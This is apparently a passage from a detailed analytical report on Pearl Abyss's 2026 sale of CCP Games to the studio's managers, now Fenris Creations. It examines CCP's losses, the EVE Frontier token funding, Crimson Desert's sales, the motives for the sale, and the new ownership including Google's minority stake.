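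According to Croda, CCP now records all new development costs as expenses immediately, while still writing down older costs that it had recorded as assets. If it had recorded about $29 million of its 2025 spending as an asset, the group would have had no operating loss that year. That amount isn't implausible for a studio building two large online games.

Spreading the costs only works if the game succeeds, though. CCP lost $21 million in 2013, and MCV reported that much of the loss came from writing off development assets that were unlikely to bring future benefits. The cancelled World of Darkness was a major part of that write-off. CCP had spent the money in earlier years, when its accounts still counted the unfinished game as an asset. The present method is more cautious, and it doesn't hide a profit that CCP could have paid out or spent.

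### The Icelandic company and the group

A second set of accounts covers only CCP ehf., the company in Reykjavík that publishes EVE Online and that the managers bought. It employed 165 people at the end of 2025, well under half of the group's staff. Its results were better than the group's every year:

| Year | Group revenue | Group net result | CCP ehf. revenue | CCP ehf. net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
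| 2022 | 56.1 | −19.0 | 68.6 | −0.2 |
| 2023 | 56.0 | −18.8 | 73.2 | +5.6 |
| 2024 | 60.2 | −19.4 | 70.4 | −2.9 |
| 2025 | 65.3 | −28.8 | 70.3 | −14.0 |

All amounts are in millions of dollars. The group's 2022 result again leaves out the write-down. The figures for CCP ehf. come from the directors' statements quoted in The Nosy Gamer (2024) and *The Final Board Of Directors' View Of CCP Games*.

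The "over $70 million" in the Fenris announcement was evidently the revenue of CCP ehf., which includes sales within the group. The Nosy Gamer had counted only $65.2 million from Pearl Abyss's earnings calls and wondered whether exchange rates explained the difference.

The customer inside the group was the Angelice Prime Foundation. The group owns no part of the foundation but controls it through contracts, so accounting rules treat it like a subsidiary. In its chart of Pearl Abyss's subsidiaries, the Korean analysts' report *동 트기 전이 가장 어둡다* ("It is darkest before dawn") lists the foundation alongside the companies CCP owns (Chae and Jeong, 2025).

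Between 2022 and 2024 the foundation paid CCP ehf. $39.98 million for "supply of services", which The Nosy Gamer takes to be the development of EVE Frontier. The two revenue figures differed by $12.5 million in 2022, $17.2 million in 2023 and $10.2 million in 2024. These differences total $39.9 million, almost exactly what the foundation paid. The $5 million difference in 2025 very probably also comes from the foundation's payments.

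The foundation's money most likely came from EVE Frontier's token investors, who put in $37.5 million in cash, close to the amount the foundation passed on. The group could not yet count this money as revenue, but it recorded the cost of the work immediately. Its losses therefore include spending that outsiders had already financed. This is probably what the directors meant when they called the 2025 investment "fully funded".

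The Nosy Gamer recalculated the group's results with the foundation's payments counted as income. This reduces the 2024 loss from $19.5 million to $9.3 million and leaves a 2023 loss of only $1.6 million. The method is a reasonable way to estimate how much of the losses CCP and its owner had to cover themselves, but it is a weaker measure of profit because the group still owes the tokens. The payments were also running out, and the same adjustment for 2025 would reduce the loss only from $28.8 million to about $24 million.

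The foundation's payments also made CCP ehf.'s results look better. The directors credited the 2023 profit of $5.6 million mainly to "outsourced development work" and savings. If the company had done the same work without the payments, it would have lost roughly $12 million that year and $19 million in 2025, ignoring tax.

Some of the group's $28.8 million loss stayed with Pearl Abyss, since the holding company most likely owed the interest on the $50 million loan, about $2.3 million a year. The business the managers acquired therefore lost somewhat less than the group. But CCP ehf.'s own accounts, the source of the revenue figure in the announcement, show a loss of $14 million for 2025. The old board signed its statement on those accounts on 21 April, two weeks before Fenris called the company profitable.

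### The strong fourth quarter

Revenue from CCP's games reached 27.3 billion won ($18.8 million) in the last quarter of 2025, the most in any quarter since Pearl Abyss bought the studio, according to The Nosy Gamer's *Pearl Abyss Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026). That was 24% more in won than a year earlier, and the ninth quarter in a row of year-over-year growth, according to Croda's *Pearl Abyss Q4 2025 Review* (2026). InvestGame puts the increase at 19%, probably because it measures in dollars. Fenris Creations called it the second-best quarter in EVE Online's history and said that November had set a monthly record.

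On the earnings call, Pearl Abyss credited Catalyst, a November expansion that changed mining and exploration and brought lapsed players back. Croda suspects that CCP also earned more from each player through sales of Omega, the game's subscription, and PLEX, a currency that players buy with real money. The accounts don't show how much each contributed, but they record a rise in unused prepaid subscriptions from $3.4 million at the end of 2024 to $5.3 million a year later. CCP could count that money as revenue only as the subscribed months passed.

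Revenue of $18.8 million in that quarter would not have covered the group's costs, which averaged almost $25 million a quarter in 2025. November alone might have been profitable if it brought in more than about $8 million.

Pearl Abyss Iceland had a larger net loss in the second half of the year than in the first. Chae and Jeong put the loss for the first six months at 15.2 billion won. The full-year loss of $28.8 million equals about 41 billion won, which leaves roughly 26 billion for the second half, which included the record quarter. Some of this loss may have been temporary. Pearl Abyss mentioned one-off costs for restructuring a subsidiary in the fourth quarter but did not name the subsidiary, and tax and exchange rates also affect a net result.

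Fenris's claim of "strong reserves" is harder to check. The group's cash rose by $1.2 million in 2025, to about $14 million, despite the loss. Croda traced the increase to unusual sources, including about $12 million from a repayable advance, $5 million from selling intangible assets and $2 million in unpaid loan interest. Croda concluded that CCP needed either new money or a very quick return to profit. Google's investment, made at the same time as the buyout, may have supplied that money, and Fenris may have been counting it as part of its reserves.

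New investment doesn't make a company profitable, however. Fenris did not explain what it meant by "profitable". The word would be accurate for EVE Online alone, and perhaps for the studio without the new games. For the whole company, it conflicts with both sets of accounts for 2025 and with the results for early 2026. Inven Global's description is much more accurate, although it leaves out 2019, which was a good year.

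### Whose fault the losses were

Arcturus blames CCP's management. In his view the studio had one great success and has "thrown themselves into all sorts of bad ideas ever since", laying people off whenever one fails. He feared that without Pearl Abyss to cover the losses, the cycle would start again, and he saw the job cuts of late 2026 as confirmation. He grants that a company has reason not to depend on a single product, but he thinks most companies never have a second good idea, and that Fenris could survive on EVE Online alone if it cut back.

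The accounts support much of this. EVE Online was growing, but CCP's other projects cost more than the game earned, and the earlier failures, from World of Darkness to the virtual-reality games, make bad luck an unlikely explanation. His claim that Pearl Abyss funded the spending is only partly right, because token investors paid for much of EVE Frontier. Management was also not acting alone, since Pearl Abyss's representatives had a majority on CCP's board and could have stopped the spending.

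The Nosy Gamer puts some of the blame on Pearl Abyss. Pearl Abyss had planned to release Crimson Desert at the end of 2021 but didn't release it until March 2026, and meanwhile its income from Black Desert fell by more than half. A parent company with a new hit every three years could have easily covered CCP's losses and funded the plans the two companies discussed in 2018. The Nosy Gamer also wonders whether Pearl Abyss pressed CCP to make its phone game, but the only evidence it offers is Pearl Abyss's own success on phones.

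This argument explains why CCP's losses became a problem for Pearl Abyss better than it explains the losses themselves, since the delay of Crimson Desert did not raise the cost of developing Vanguard. Pearl Abyss had an operating loss of 14.8 billion won in 2025, while the group around CCP lost $29 million before interest and tax, or about 41 billion won. Without CCP, Pearl Abyss would probably have made an operating profit that year.

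### What the losses explain about the price

A buyer normally pays for the profit a company is likely to make. In 2018, Pearl Abyss paid $225 million for CCP, about 17 times the $13.6 million the studio earned the following year. In 2026, CCP had no profit, and any buyer would have to fund further losses immediately. That alone would lower the price, and it gave Pearl Abyss a reason to accept a lower offer.

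But a new owner could end most of the losses by cancelling the new games. The price should then depend mainly on what EVE Online earns by itself, which varies greatly with its share of development and marketing spending. Outsiders don't know that share. On rough figures for 2025, with all administrative costs charged to EVE Online, the game would have earned about $15 million if it took 30% of that spending, about $8 million at 40%, and almost nothing at 50%. A price of $120 million would be cheap at 30% and expensive at 50%. CCP's managers knew the real share, and Pearl Abyss could have found it out through its majority on the board.

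The losses also reflect spending on Vanguard and Frontier, which now belong to the buyers. Most of the cost of developing the two games up to May 2026 appeared in Pearl Abyss's accounts, but the new owners will receive the profits if the games succeed, and Pearl Abyss will have only its token rights. The low price was justified if the games fail, but the 2025 loss doesn't show whether they will, because it would be the same either way.

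The losses also do not account for the whole fall in the studio's price since 2018. The earlier price included hopes for China that had since faded, and investors had become less generous towards game companies. When Garratt (2026), in *For all humanity*, asked Pétursson about buying the studio back for roughly half its sale price, Pétursson said "We just live in a different world than in 2018" and did not mention the studio's financial results.

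## Pearl Abyss's strategy and Crimson Desert

Pearl Abyss's fortunes changed even more than CCP's between 2018 and 2026. It was very profitable when it bought the studio, but it made an operating loss every year from 2023 to 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, it made a larger operating profit than in any full year since the purchase. The profit came from Crimson Desert, a fantasy game that Pearl Abyss released on 19 March, six weeks before it agreed to sell CCP. Pearl Abyss was reportedly looking for a buyer for CCP nine months before the game came out, so the game's success probably didn't lead to the sale, despite the timing.

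### Black Desert's decline and the wait for a new game

Pearl Abyss still depended on Black Desert after buying CCP. In 2024, Black Desert brought in 75.3% of the group's game revenue and EVE the other 24.7%, according to Chae and Jeong. EVE's share was up from 15.2% in 2020, but much of the increase came from Black Desert's decline. Between 2021 and 2024, EVE's annual revenue grew by 8.5 billion won, while Black Desert's fell by 57.6 billion.

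The Nosy Gamer estimates that Black Desert's revenue fell 55% from 2019 to 2024. This appears to be based on dollar figures, which fell from about $410 million to $183 million. In won, revenue fell 48%, from roughly 477 billion to 250 billion. The drop in annual revenue, about $226 million, was almost exactly what Pearl Abyss had paid for CCP.

Most of the lost revenue came from mobile games. The group's mobile revenue fell from 323.8 billion won in 2019 to 72.5 billion in 2024, while its PC revenue rose by half, according to Chae and Jeong. They attribute the fall to the ageing of Black Desert Mobile and the growing popularity of casual phone games. The long-awaited Chinese version of Black Desert Mobile opened in April 2022, did poorly and closed in January 2025.

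Pearl Abyss was also hiring and spending more on development. Its operating profit fell from 157.3 billion won in 2020 to 43 billion in 2021 and 16.4 billion in 2022, before the three years of losses.

Pearl Abyss needed a new game, but it repeatedly delayed Crimson Desert. It first showed the game in 2019 and planned to release it in the last quarter of 2021. In the second half of 2024 it said the game was in the final stage of development, and that December it gave the end of 2025 as the release date. In August 2025 it postponed the game again, to early 2026. According to the Nosy Gamer's report on the February 2026 earnings call, executives blamed part of the delay on developing a new game engine, BlackSpace, at the same time as the game.

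Crimson Desert is mainly a single-player game for PCs and consoles. PlayStation Blog's *Crimson Desert launches March 19, new story trailer revealed* describes the player character, Kliff, as trying to reunite a band called the Greymanes on the continent of Pywel. Players buy the game once, whereas Black Desert and EVE Online earn money for as long as people keep playing. A hit sold this way can earn a lot within weeks, but its sales then fall quickly.

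### The launch and the months after it

Critics could publish their reviews from the evening of 18 March. The game's average score on Metacritic, a site that combines critics' ratings, was 78 out of 100. Investors had hoped for a score in the mid-to-high 80s, according to AltChar's *Pearl Abyss shares drop nearly 30%* (2026). According to Game World Observer's summary, reviewers liked the large open world but found the story bland, the controls awkward and the game mechanics too numerous.

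Pearl Abyss's shares fell from 65,600 to 46,000 won the next day, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Crimson Desert studio Pearl Abyss sees share price plummet by nearly 30%*. The 29.9% drop was just under the Korean exchange's 30% limit on daily falls. The Nosy Gamer puts the two-day loss at 36.6%, which implies a price of about 41,600 won.

Sales were much better than investors had feared. Pearl Abyss (2026) reported two million copies sold on the first day, three million within four days, four million within 12 and five million within 26. The game reached five million in mid-April, about two weeks before the board approved the sale of CCP. Pearl Abyss's shares rose by 27.76% on 25 March and peaked at about 77,400 won in early April, according to InvestGame, well above their price before the reviews.

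Crimson Desert's sales fell quickly, from four million copies by the end of March to 2.11 million from April to June and about 680,000 from July to September, for a total of roughly 6.8 million. Revenue fell faster than unit sales because the average price Pearl Abyss received also dropped, from about 74,000 won in the first quarter to 59,000 in the third. The third-quarter price reflected the game's first discount and a stronger won, according to Output Lag's *Crimson Desert studio Pearl Abyss is expanding AI* (2026).

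| Quarter | Black Desert revenue | Crimson Desert revenue | Total revenue | Operating profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2025 | 63.0 | – | 68.1 | 0.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 61.6 | 266.5 | 328.5 | 212.1 |
| Q2 2026 | 55.0 | 136.1 | 192.6 | 67.6 |
| Q3 2026 | 61.0 | 40.6 | 101.5 | 20.7 |

All amounts are in billions of won and exclude CCP. The third-quarter figure for Black Desert is from 문's (2026) Korean report, *펄어비스, 3분기 영업익 207억원…연내 신작 '도깨비' 현황 공개*. By that quarter, Black Desert was again earning more than Crimson Desert.

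Part of the second-quarter fall in profit was temporary. Pearl Abyss paid its staff bonuses for the launch, which nearly doubled its labour costs, and shops held back 20% of what they owed for boxed copies as security against refunds. Even so, Pearl Abyss (2026) had to cut its August forecast for the year's operating profit from 488–573 billion won to 316–345 billion. Third-quarter operating profit was also weak, at 20.7 billion won. The broker Meritz Securities had expected 33.5 billion, according to DoNews' *《红色沙漠》销量回落，韩国Pearl Abyss Q3营业利润预计环比腰斩*. In November Pearl Abyss warned that the fourth quarter might also fall slightly short, because most of its sales are abroad and the won had strengthened.

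Crimson Desert was still a large success. It brought in 443 billion won by the end of September, against a reported cost of 200 billion won. A paid expansion, Charting the Unknown, followed on 30 October, and Pearl Abyss plans a version for Nintendo's Switch 2 in the first half of 2027.

Pearl Abyss's difficulty is the gap before its next big game, DokeV, an open-world adventure in which players find and befriend goblins from Korean folklore. The game was still in pre-production in May 2026, and the company aims to release it in the second half of 2028. Investors seem to have noticed the gap, as Google's stock page showed the shares at about 36,300 won in early July, lower than after the disappointing reviews.

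### From the first sale report to the deal

In June 2025, the Korean news outlet MTN reported that Pearl Abyss had asked several game companies whether they wanted to buy CCP. According to Palumbo's *CCP Games Reportedly Put Up for Sale by Pearl Abyss*, MTN said Pearl Abyss wanted to focus on its own games, such as Crimson Desert and DokeV. InvestGame's *Pearl Abyss to Sell CCP Games?* (2025) added that Pearl Abyss had reportedly hired an outside firm to manage the sale.

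Pearl Abyss did not deny MTN's report. It told the website Insider Gaming that it regularly reviewed its strategy, but that "no decisions have been made, and we have nothing to announce at this time". CCP declined to comment, according to Straw's *Pearl Abyss Issues Statement On CCP Games Sales Rumors*. Pearl Abyss's reply is consistent with MTN's report, since a company can sound out buyers without having decided to sell.

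In February 2026, Croda wrote on the blog marketsforISK that there had been no news of a sale since July. Pearl Abyss executives didn't mention one on that month's earnings call, where they talked about two EVE expansions planned for the year. The company also didn't list CCP as held for sale in its accounts for 31 December.

It did so in the accounts for 31 March, so the sale must have become highly probable during the first quarter. Crimson Desert had been on sale for only 12 days when that quarter ended. The two sides could hardly have gone from first talks to a highly probable sale in that time, because the buyers had to raise $100 million and the price included rights to tokens that didn't exist yet. Talks were therefore very likely under way before anyone knew how Crimson Desert would sell.

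By 30 April, Pearl Abyss's board knew that Crimson Desert had sold more than five million copies. It could still have reconsidered the deal, but it went ahead. The game's success may help explain why the company was willing to finish the deal at a loss, though it can't explain why the company began looking for a buyer.

### Did Pearl Abyss need the money?

TechRaptor's *Crimson Desert Studio Pearl Abyss Sells Eve Online Dev CCP for $120m* reports that the purpose of the sale was to "improve financial structure and increase management efficiency". That could describe a company short of cash. Such a company would normally have little money in the bank and trouble repaying its debts, and it would keep the proceeds from selling CCP.

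At the end of June 2026, Pearl Abyss had 314.6 billion won in cash, 385.8 billion in short-term financial instruments and 71.2 billion in long-term debt. The sale of CCP contributed about 150 billion won of the cash and short-term instruments, so Pearl Abyss would still have had about 550 billion without it.

The June figures include months of income from Crimson Desert, so Pearl Abyss's finances before the launch are a fairer test. At the end of 2025, the company had 352 billion won in cash and short-term instruments and 56.2 billion in long-term debt. Its reserves had fallen from about 647 billion in 2021, but it had used much of the difference to repay debt. Chae and Jeong's figures imply that its reserves minus its borrowings rose from about 226 billion won in 2021 to 293 billion in 2024.

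Pearl Abyss borrowed another 15 billion won in early 2026, with its headquarters as collateral. The amount is tiny next to its reserves, so the loan is weak evidence of financial pressure just before Crimson Desert's launch.

Pearl Abyss's actions after the sale are also evidence against a cash shortage, because companies that need money to survive don't usually give it to shareholders. In June it began a programme to buy back 100 billion won of its own shares, about two-thirds of the cash it had received for CCP, and promised its first dividend.

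Caution is a more plausible motive than need, at least for the search in 2025. Pearl Abyss was losing money at the time and had again postponed Crimson Desert, its main new game. If the game had failed, the company's reserves would have had to last until DokeV was released, but that risk had passed by April 2026.

### Concentrating on its own games

To explain the sale, Pearl Abyss told Inven Global that buying CCP had been a sound decision at the time, but that the games business and its own "strategic priorities have shifted significantly since then". MTN had reported the same motive ten months earlier, which makes the explanation more credible. The Nosy Gamer is less trusting because, in its view, Pearl Abyss's executives had been evasive about the state of Crimson Desert for years.

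If Pearl Abyss wanted to concentrate on its own games, it would likely have moved people and money to them, and it did move people. In February 2026, chief executive Heo Jin-young said many developers would join the DokeV team once Crimson Desert was out, according to DigitalToday. By November, Pearl Abyss had moved more developers to DokeV. Plan 8, a shooter still at the concept stage, will come later.

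But none of these developers came from CCP, which had its own staff and technology, so selling it didn't free any programmers for DokeV. At most, the sale freed executives' time and the money that had been covering CCP's losses. Pearl Abyss did not use that money to expand. It planned to hire only for essential positions in 2026, and its headcount fell to 996 by the end of September.

The sale also took away a large source of revenue while Pearl Abyss was trying not to depend on one game. EVE Online brought in 92.8 billion of the group's 365.6 billion won in revenue in 2025, or about a quarter. WN Hub, citing GamesIndustry.biz, reported that the share before Crimson Desert was about a third. That figure is somewhat too high and probably comes from the strong last quarter, when EVE accounted for 30% of game revenue.

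EVE brought in a quarter of Pearl Abyss's revenue, which would have been hard to give up while Black Desert was the company's only other source of income. Pearl Abyss kept EVE until it had a replacement in Crimson Desert, which in its first 12 days brought in almost three times as much as EVE had in all of 2025. This is the clearest connection between the new game and the sale of CCP. BlockchainGamer.biz goes further and calls the success of Pearl Abyss's own titles one of the reasons the company was keen to sell, even at a loss.

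The replacement faded quickly, though. Black Desert supplied 60% of Pearl Abyss's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If Pearl Abyss had kept CCP, and EVE had matched its average quarterly revenue for 2025, EVE would have supplied almost a fifth of the total. With DokeV two years away, Pearl Abyss is again relying heavily on Black Desert, a dependence it had bought CCP to reduce.

### Taking CCP's losses off the accounts

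Pearl Abyss's wish to shed CCP's losses explains more of its decision to sell. Consistent with that motive, the group's results look much better without the studio. After the sale, Pearl Abyss restated its 2025 quarterly figures to exclude CCP, which turned an operating loss of 14.8 billion won into a profit of 32.2 billion won. Without CCP, Pearl Abyss's three straight years of losses would have ended a year earlier.

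Analysts and industry experts welcomed the sale, according to Inven Global, because it removed a business that had weighed on Pearl Abyss's consolidated accounts for years.

The timing of the sale seems odd at first. In the first quarter of 2026, CCP's net loss of 12.1 billion won was only 7% of the 170 billion won that Pearl Abyss earned from everything else. The losses would have hurt the group far more in 2024 or 2025, when it had no profit to offset them.

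The sale makes more sense if Pearl Abyss was thinking about the years after the launch. On the day the sale closed, Jishnu (2026) reported that analysts expected Crimson Desert's revenue to drop by 80% in 2027 and the group's operating profit to fall to 77 billion won. These forecasts probably still included CCP, because their revenue total for 2026 leaves about 96 billion won for sources other than Black Desert and Crimson Desert, close to what EVE earned in 2025. If analysts assumed that CCP would lose about 47 billion won in 2027, the difference between the two sets of 2025 results, removing CCP would raise their profit forecast by about 60%.

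Pearl Abyss made an operating profit of 20.7 billion won in the third quarter of 2026. At the pace of early 2026, CCP's losses would have reduced that profit by about 12 billion won, or more than half.

Pearl Abyss could also have cancelled EVE Vanguard and EVE Frontier instead of selling, but that would have meant cutting jobs and a dispute with the investors who had already paid for Frontier's tokens. The sale passed both problems to the buyer.

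### Was there another bidder?

Palumbo, in *Pearl Abyss Dumps EVE Online Back to CCP’s CEO for $120M*, took the management buyout as proof that the attempt to find an outside buyer had "clearly" failed. This inference from the outcome is reasonable, since a seller with few offers tends to search for a long time, end up with a buyer it already knows and make concessions on the terms. Pearl Abyss sold CCP to the studio's own managers ten months after the first report, accepted tokens for a sixth of the price and guaranteed its promises about the company up to the full cash amount.

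No outside bidder has been named, but companies that consider buying a business and decide against it rarely announce that, so this is weak evidence that no one else was interested. Pearl Abyss says it considered various strategies before selling to the managers, which doesn't show whether any other company made an offer. The managers may also have bid the most because they believed in the new games.

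There were buyers for old online games. In 2024, the investment firms CVC Capital Partners and Haveli Investments reportedly paid more than $1.1 billion for Jagex, the British maker of RuneScape. In June 2025, InvestGame suggested Jagex as the closest comparison to CCP and listed private equity funds and other online game companies, including Jagex, as likely bidders. But it said such buyers want stable cash flow, and CCP was spending far more than it earned. An investor who wanted only EVE Online would first have had to close CCP's other projects, which players might not have forgiven.

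A lack of rival bidders best explains the price, because a seller without an urgent need for cash would normally turn down a low offer if it expected a better one. Waiting would have cost Pearl Abyss money, since CCP was losing it at a rate of about 49 billion won a year. If Pearl Abyss had covered those losses for a year, a later buyer would have had to pay about $153 million, 28% more than the managers did, to leave it no worse off.

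Pearl Abyss wanted to be rid of the losses by 2025, and Crimson Desert then made it possible for the company to give up EVE's revenue. Pearl Abyss could afford to refuse $120 million, but with no better offer known, it had little to gain by refusing.

### Pétursson's "deconsolidation"

Pétursson describes the sale as a separation that suited both sides. He told PocketGamer.biz's *In the Hot Seat* (2026) that Crimson Desert's success was taking up all of Pearl Abyss's attention while his studio had its own "crazy portfolio", and that "we are probably better off going our own way". He also saw the discount as a sign of a wider change in the games industry. "I think we're in some deconsolidation phase right now," he said, describing it as "rapid, unplanned disassembly", a play on rocket engineers' euphemism for an explosion. He expects more studios to leave their owners.

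Both companies had reason to describe the split as friendly. Pearl Abyss used almost the same language as CCP, calling the sale "mutually beneficial" and leaving open the possibility of working together. But if the 2025 reports were right, it had offered CCP to other companies first. CCP's managers may have wanted independence all along, but Pearl Abyss seems to have initiated the split.

Other sales give the wider argument some support. In March 2024 the Swedish group Embracer, which had bought dozens of studios, sold Saber Interactive for about $247 million to a company controlled by Saber's co-founder, Matthew Karch. Embracer had agreed to pay up to $525 million for Saber four years earlier. The sale closely resembles CCP's, and both original prices included a large earn-out, but Embracer was selling studios to reduce its debt and Pearl Abyss was not. Such separations aren't new. The managers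 of IO Interactive, the Danish maker of the Hitman games, bought their studio from the Japanese publisher Square Enix in 2017, a year before Pearl Abyss bought CCP.

Investors had also become less willing to pay for game companies in general. By Chae and Jeong's figures, Pearl Abyss itself traded at 22.7 times annual sales in 2021 and only 5.2 times in 2024. CCP's price fell from about four and a half times sales in 2018 to less than two in 2026, and much of that drop may have had little to do with the studio.

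Jagex's buyers paid over a billion dollars for an old online game during the same supposed break-up of the industry, so a general fall in prices can't explain why CCP sold for so much less. Jagex offered its buyers a dependable income, which CCP's buyers could hope for only after paying for two unfinished games.

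## Ownership, Google's stake and the meaning of independence

Fenris Creations has called itself independent since the buyout. In the games industry, the word usually means that no publisher or larger group owns the studio. Fenris fits that definition because Pearl Abyss no longer holds any shares and Google holds only a minority stake.

Fenris's independence depends on who owns it, who can make or block its decisions, where its money comes from, and who controls EVE and its players' data. A studio without a parent company can still have little say over its future. An investor with a small stake may be able to veto important decisions, and a lender may be able to force a sale. A studio that loses money needs someone to cover the losses. A studio can also sign away control of its game or its players' data without selling any shares.

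### Who owns the shares

Fenris Creations said in May that it was owned by its senior management and "long-term investors", and said separately that Google had taken a minority stake. Ground News' *Pearl Abyss Sells CCP Back to CEO at a Loss* (2026), a collection of press summaries, includes Icelandic reports that name the fund management company Aldir ehf. and the investment company Omega ehf. as two of the investors. In the statement quoted there, the studio said many of its key executives were also owners, but did not name them. Pétursson is almost certainly one of them, since he led the buyout.

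"Long-term" may describe these investors' plans, or it may refer to people who had backed the studio before the Korean purchase. It can't mean that they had held shares all along, because Pearl Abyss owned every share from 2018 to 2026. The chairman, Birgir Már Ragnarsson, is one of the earlier backers, having represented Novator at CCP until the 2018 sale. Ægisson (2026), in *Mælir með Birgi Má og Steingrími í stjórn Heima*, describes him as one of Omega's two owners, so he now has his own money in the studio. He has come back at about half the price that Novator and its partners received, though Novator itself is not among the named buyers.

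Birgir Már is also connected to the studio's landlord. CCP's headquarters are in Gróska, an office building in Reykjavík's Vatnsmýri district. Heimar (2025), an Icelandic property company, announced in June 2025 that it had bought the building in exchange for new Heimar shares. Omega was to acquire some of those shares from Björgólfur Thor Björgólfsson, the businessman behind Novator, and become Heimar's largest shareholder with about 12.5%. In the same notice, Birgir Már, then chairman of Gróska, recalled working with CCP's chief executive to plan the building as a headquarters for the company. In February 2026, Heimar's nomination committee recommended him for the board, according to Ægisson.

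If Omega has kept those shares, the chairman of Fenris has an interest in the rent that Fenris pays. The conflict is small, because Omega would gain only about an eighth of any extra rent through Heimar and would bear part of that rent as an owner of Fenris. A board can also ask a member to step aside when it discusses a lease. But an office is a large fixed cost for a studio that is losing money, and Fenris promised in May to keep its headquarters in Vatnsmýri.

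The owners have not published how many shares each holds. Managers can lead a buyout and end up with a minority of the shares, so the term "management buyout" doesn't establish that they own most of the company. Pearl Abyss received $100 million in cash. If the buyers borrowed nothing and all paid the same price per share, the managers would have needed more than $50 million for a majority, which is a lot of money for executives of a studio this size. Investors often grant managers extra shares or options as an incentive, so the managers may hold more than their payment alone would have bought. Even so, Omega, Aldir and Google together may well own more of the company than its managers do.

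Having a fund manager among the owners could also limit how long the arrangement lasts. Funds commonly have to return money to their investors within a set number of years by selling their investments. If Aldir invested through such a fund, it will eventually want to sell its shares, however long the studio expects EVE to run.

Official records may contain some of the missing information. Iceland requires companies to register their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. On the registration form from RSK, the Icelandic tax authority, companies report percentages of ownership and voting rights separately because the two can differ. A registration for Fenris could show whether any individual has a large holding. It would probably reveal less about Google's stake, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, has many shareholders, none of whom is likely to count as a beneficial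 owner of Fenris.

It is also unclear which company Google owns part of. The buyers acquired CCP through a holding company, Second Genesis, and Google may have shares in that company or directly in the studio. A shareholder in Second Genesis votes on what the holding company does, and the holding company votes on the studio, so the contracts between the owners would matter more than the studio's own rules.

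### What a minority shareholder can block

Under Iceland's law on private limited companies, holders of more than half the votes can decide most matters at a shareholders' meeting and normally choose most or all of the board. Changing the articles of association, the company's basic rules, generally requires two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the share capital represented at the meeting. A shareholder with more than a third can therefore block such a change alone, while one with 10% would need the support of other shareholders.

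The law gives a small shareholder little power over a sale. Each owner can normally sell its own shares, so if Omega, Aldir and the managers all accepted an offer, Google could end up holding shares in a company with a new majority owner. Large investors therefore usually ask for contractual protection before investing.

Such protection can be strong. *Blackrock eignast yfir fimmtungshlut eftir niðurfellingu á milljarða skuldum* (Ægisson, 2023) reports that the American fund manager BlackRock received just over a fifth of the ordinary shares in Icelandic Water Holdings, a bottled-water company, after cancelling nearly four billion krónur of debt. BlackRock also joined a group of leading shareholders who could veto a sale or new share issue that valued the company below about 25 billion krónur, a power its shares alone would not have given it.

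Google could have negotiated something similar with Fenris, and nobody outside the deal can tell from the published terms. Three rights would affect the studio's independence most:

- A seat on the board would give Google one vote among several, and a view of the studio's plans and accounts.
- A veto could cover a sale, new borrowing, new shares or a change of chief executive. It would let Google stop the studio from acting, but not order it to do anything.
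- A right of first refusal would let Google match any outside offer before the other owners could accept it.

The right of first refusal could have the largest effect in the long run, though it sounds the mildest. Some companies would not bid because they might spend months and a lot of money preparing an offer, and Google could then buy the studio at the same price. The other owners would then have fewer offers when they wanted to sell, and Google would be the natural buyer.

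Fenris Creations says its own board now governs it, under a model close to the one it had before 2018. The announcement names only one board member, Birgir Már. This is still a clear change from before, when Pearl Abyss had a majority on the board and, as sole shareholder, could replace the other members.

### How much Google may have paid

The size of Google's investment is undisclosed, as PocketGamer.biz's *Eve Online studio CCP rebrands to Fenris Creations* noted at the time. Some coverage did not clearly separate the investment from the purchase. BlockchainGamer.biz's *Google DeepMind takes a minority stake in rebranded EVE dev Fenris Creations* presented the stake as news of how the $120 million deal "has been financed", which could easily lead readers to conclude that DeepMind had paid for the studio.

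Google did not fund the whole buyback. Second Genesis bought the shares, and Pearl Abyss received $100 million in cash and the remaining sixth of the price in token rights. If Google had supplied all the cash in return for a minority stake, the other owners would have received most of the company for nothing.

The investor was Google, not its AI laboratory, DeepMind. InvestGame's *Fenris Creations* (2026) and BlockchainGamer.biz both attribute the stake to DeepMind, but the law firm Ashurst says it advised Google on the investment and DeepMind on the research. Ashurst is the better source because it handled the contracts.

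The stake that a given sum would buy depends on where the money went. Google may have bought new shares from the studio, or it may have helped pay Pearl Abyss through Second Genesis. The table below uses hypothetical amounts and assumes that all owners paid the same price per share.

| Hypothetical investment | Cash goes to the studio, valued at $120 million beforehand | Cash pays part of the $100 million, with no borrowing | Cash pays part of the $100 million, of which buyers borrow $40 million |
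| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 million | 4.0% | 5% | 8.3% |
| $10 million | 7.7% | 10% | 16.7% |
| $20 million | 14.3% | 20% | 33.3% |
| $40 million | 25.0% | 40% | 66.7%, so no longer a minority |

In the second column, for example, investing $10 million in a business already worth $120 million buys 10/130 of it, or 7.7%. In the last column the owners put in only $60 million, so the same $10 million is a sixth of their total. Borrowing gives each investor a larger share for the same money, but leaves the owners with a debt.

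Any of these sums, though tiny for Google, would be substantial for Fenris, but it would not cover the studio's losses for long. CCP had an operating loss of about $11 million between January and early May 2026, or roughly $2.7 million a month. At that rate, $10 million would last less than four months and $20 million less than eight. Google's investment would have to be much larger to replace the support of an owner who covers losses year after year.

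### Other sources of money

The buyers have not disclosed any bank loan. Fenris Creations lists the Icelandic bank Arion and the investment bank Aream & Co. as its financial advisers, but a bank can advise on a purchase without lending for it. A partner and an associate at the law firm Ashurst advised on "the finance aspects of the transaction", in addition to the lawyers who handled the investment itself. Finance work at a large law firm usually concerns loans, which hints at borrowing. They may have examined a new loan for the buyout, or only the debts the studio already had, such as the $15 million advance.

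Lenders prefer borrowers with dependable profits, which CCP lacked. A bank might still have lent against the income from EVE Online, perhaps if the studio limited its spending on other games. A hypothetical loan of $40 million at 8% would cost $3.2 million a year in interest, more than the group had owed on its $50 million loan from Pearl Abyss. That expense would give managers a reason to cut costs quickly, and a bank worried about repayment could have more influence over the studio than a shareholder with a tenth of the votes.

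Players remain by far the largest source of regular income. They spent $60.8 million in CCP's games in 2025, most of it in EVE Online. This gives them power that neither Google nor the bank has, because if many subscribers left in protest at a decision, the studio would lose money it could not easily replace. The backers of EVE Frontier have a different claim, since Fenris already has their money and owes them tokens in return.

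Since May, no owner is known to have promised to cover the studio's losses, the gap that worried Arcturus. It is debatable whether that makes Fenris less independent. The studio can start a game without asking Pearl Abyss's directors, but it must also find the money for it.

### Two agreements with the same group

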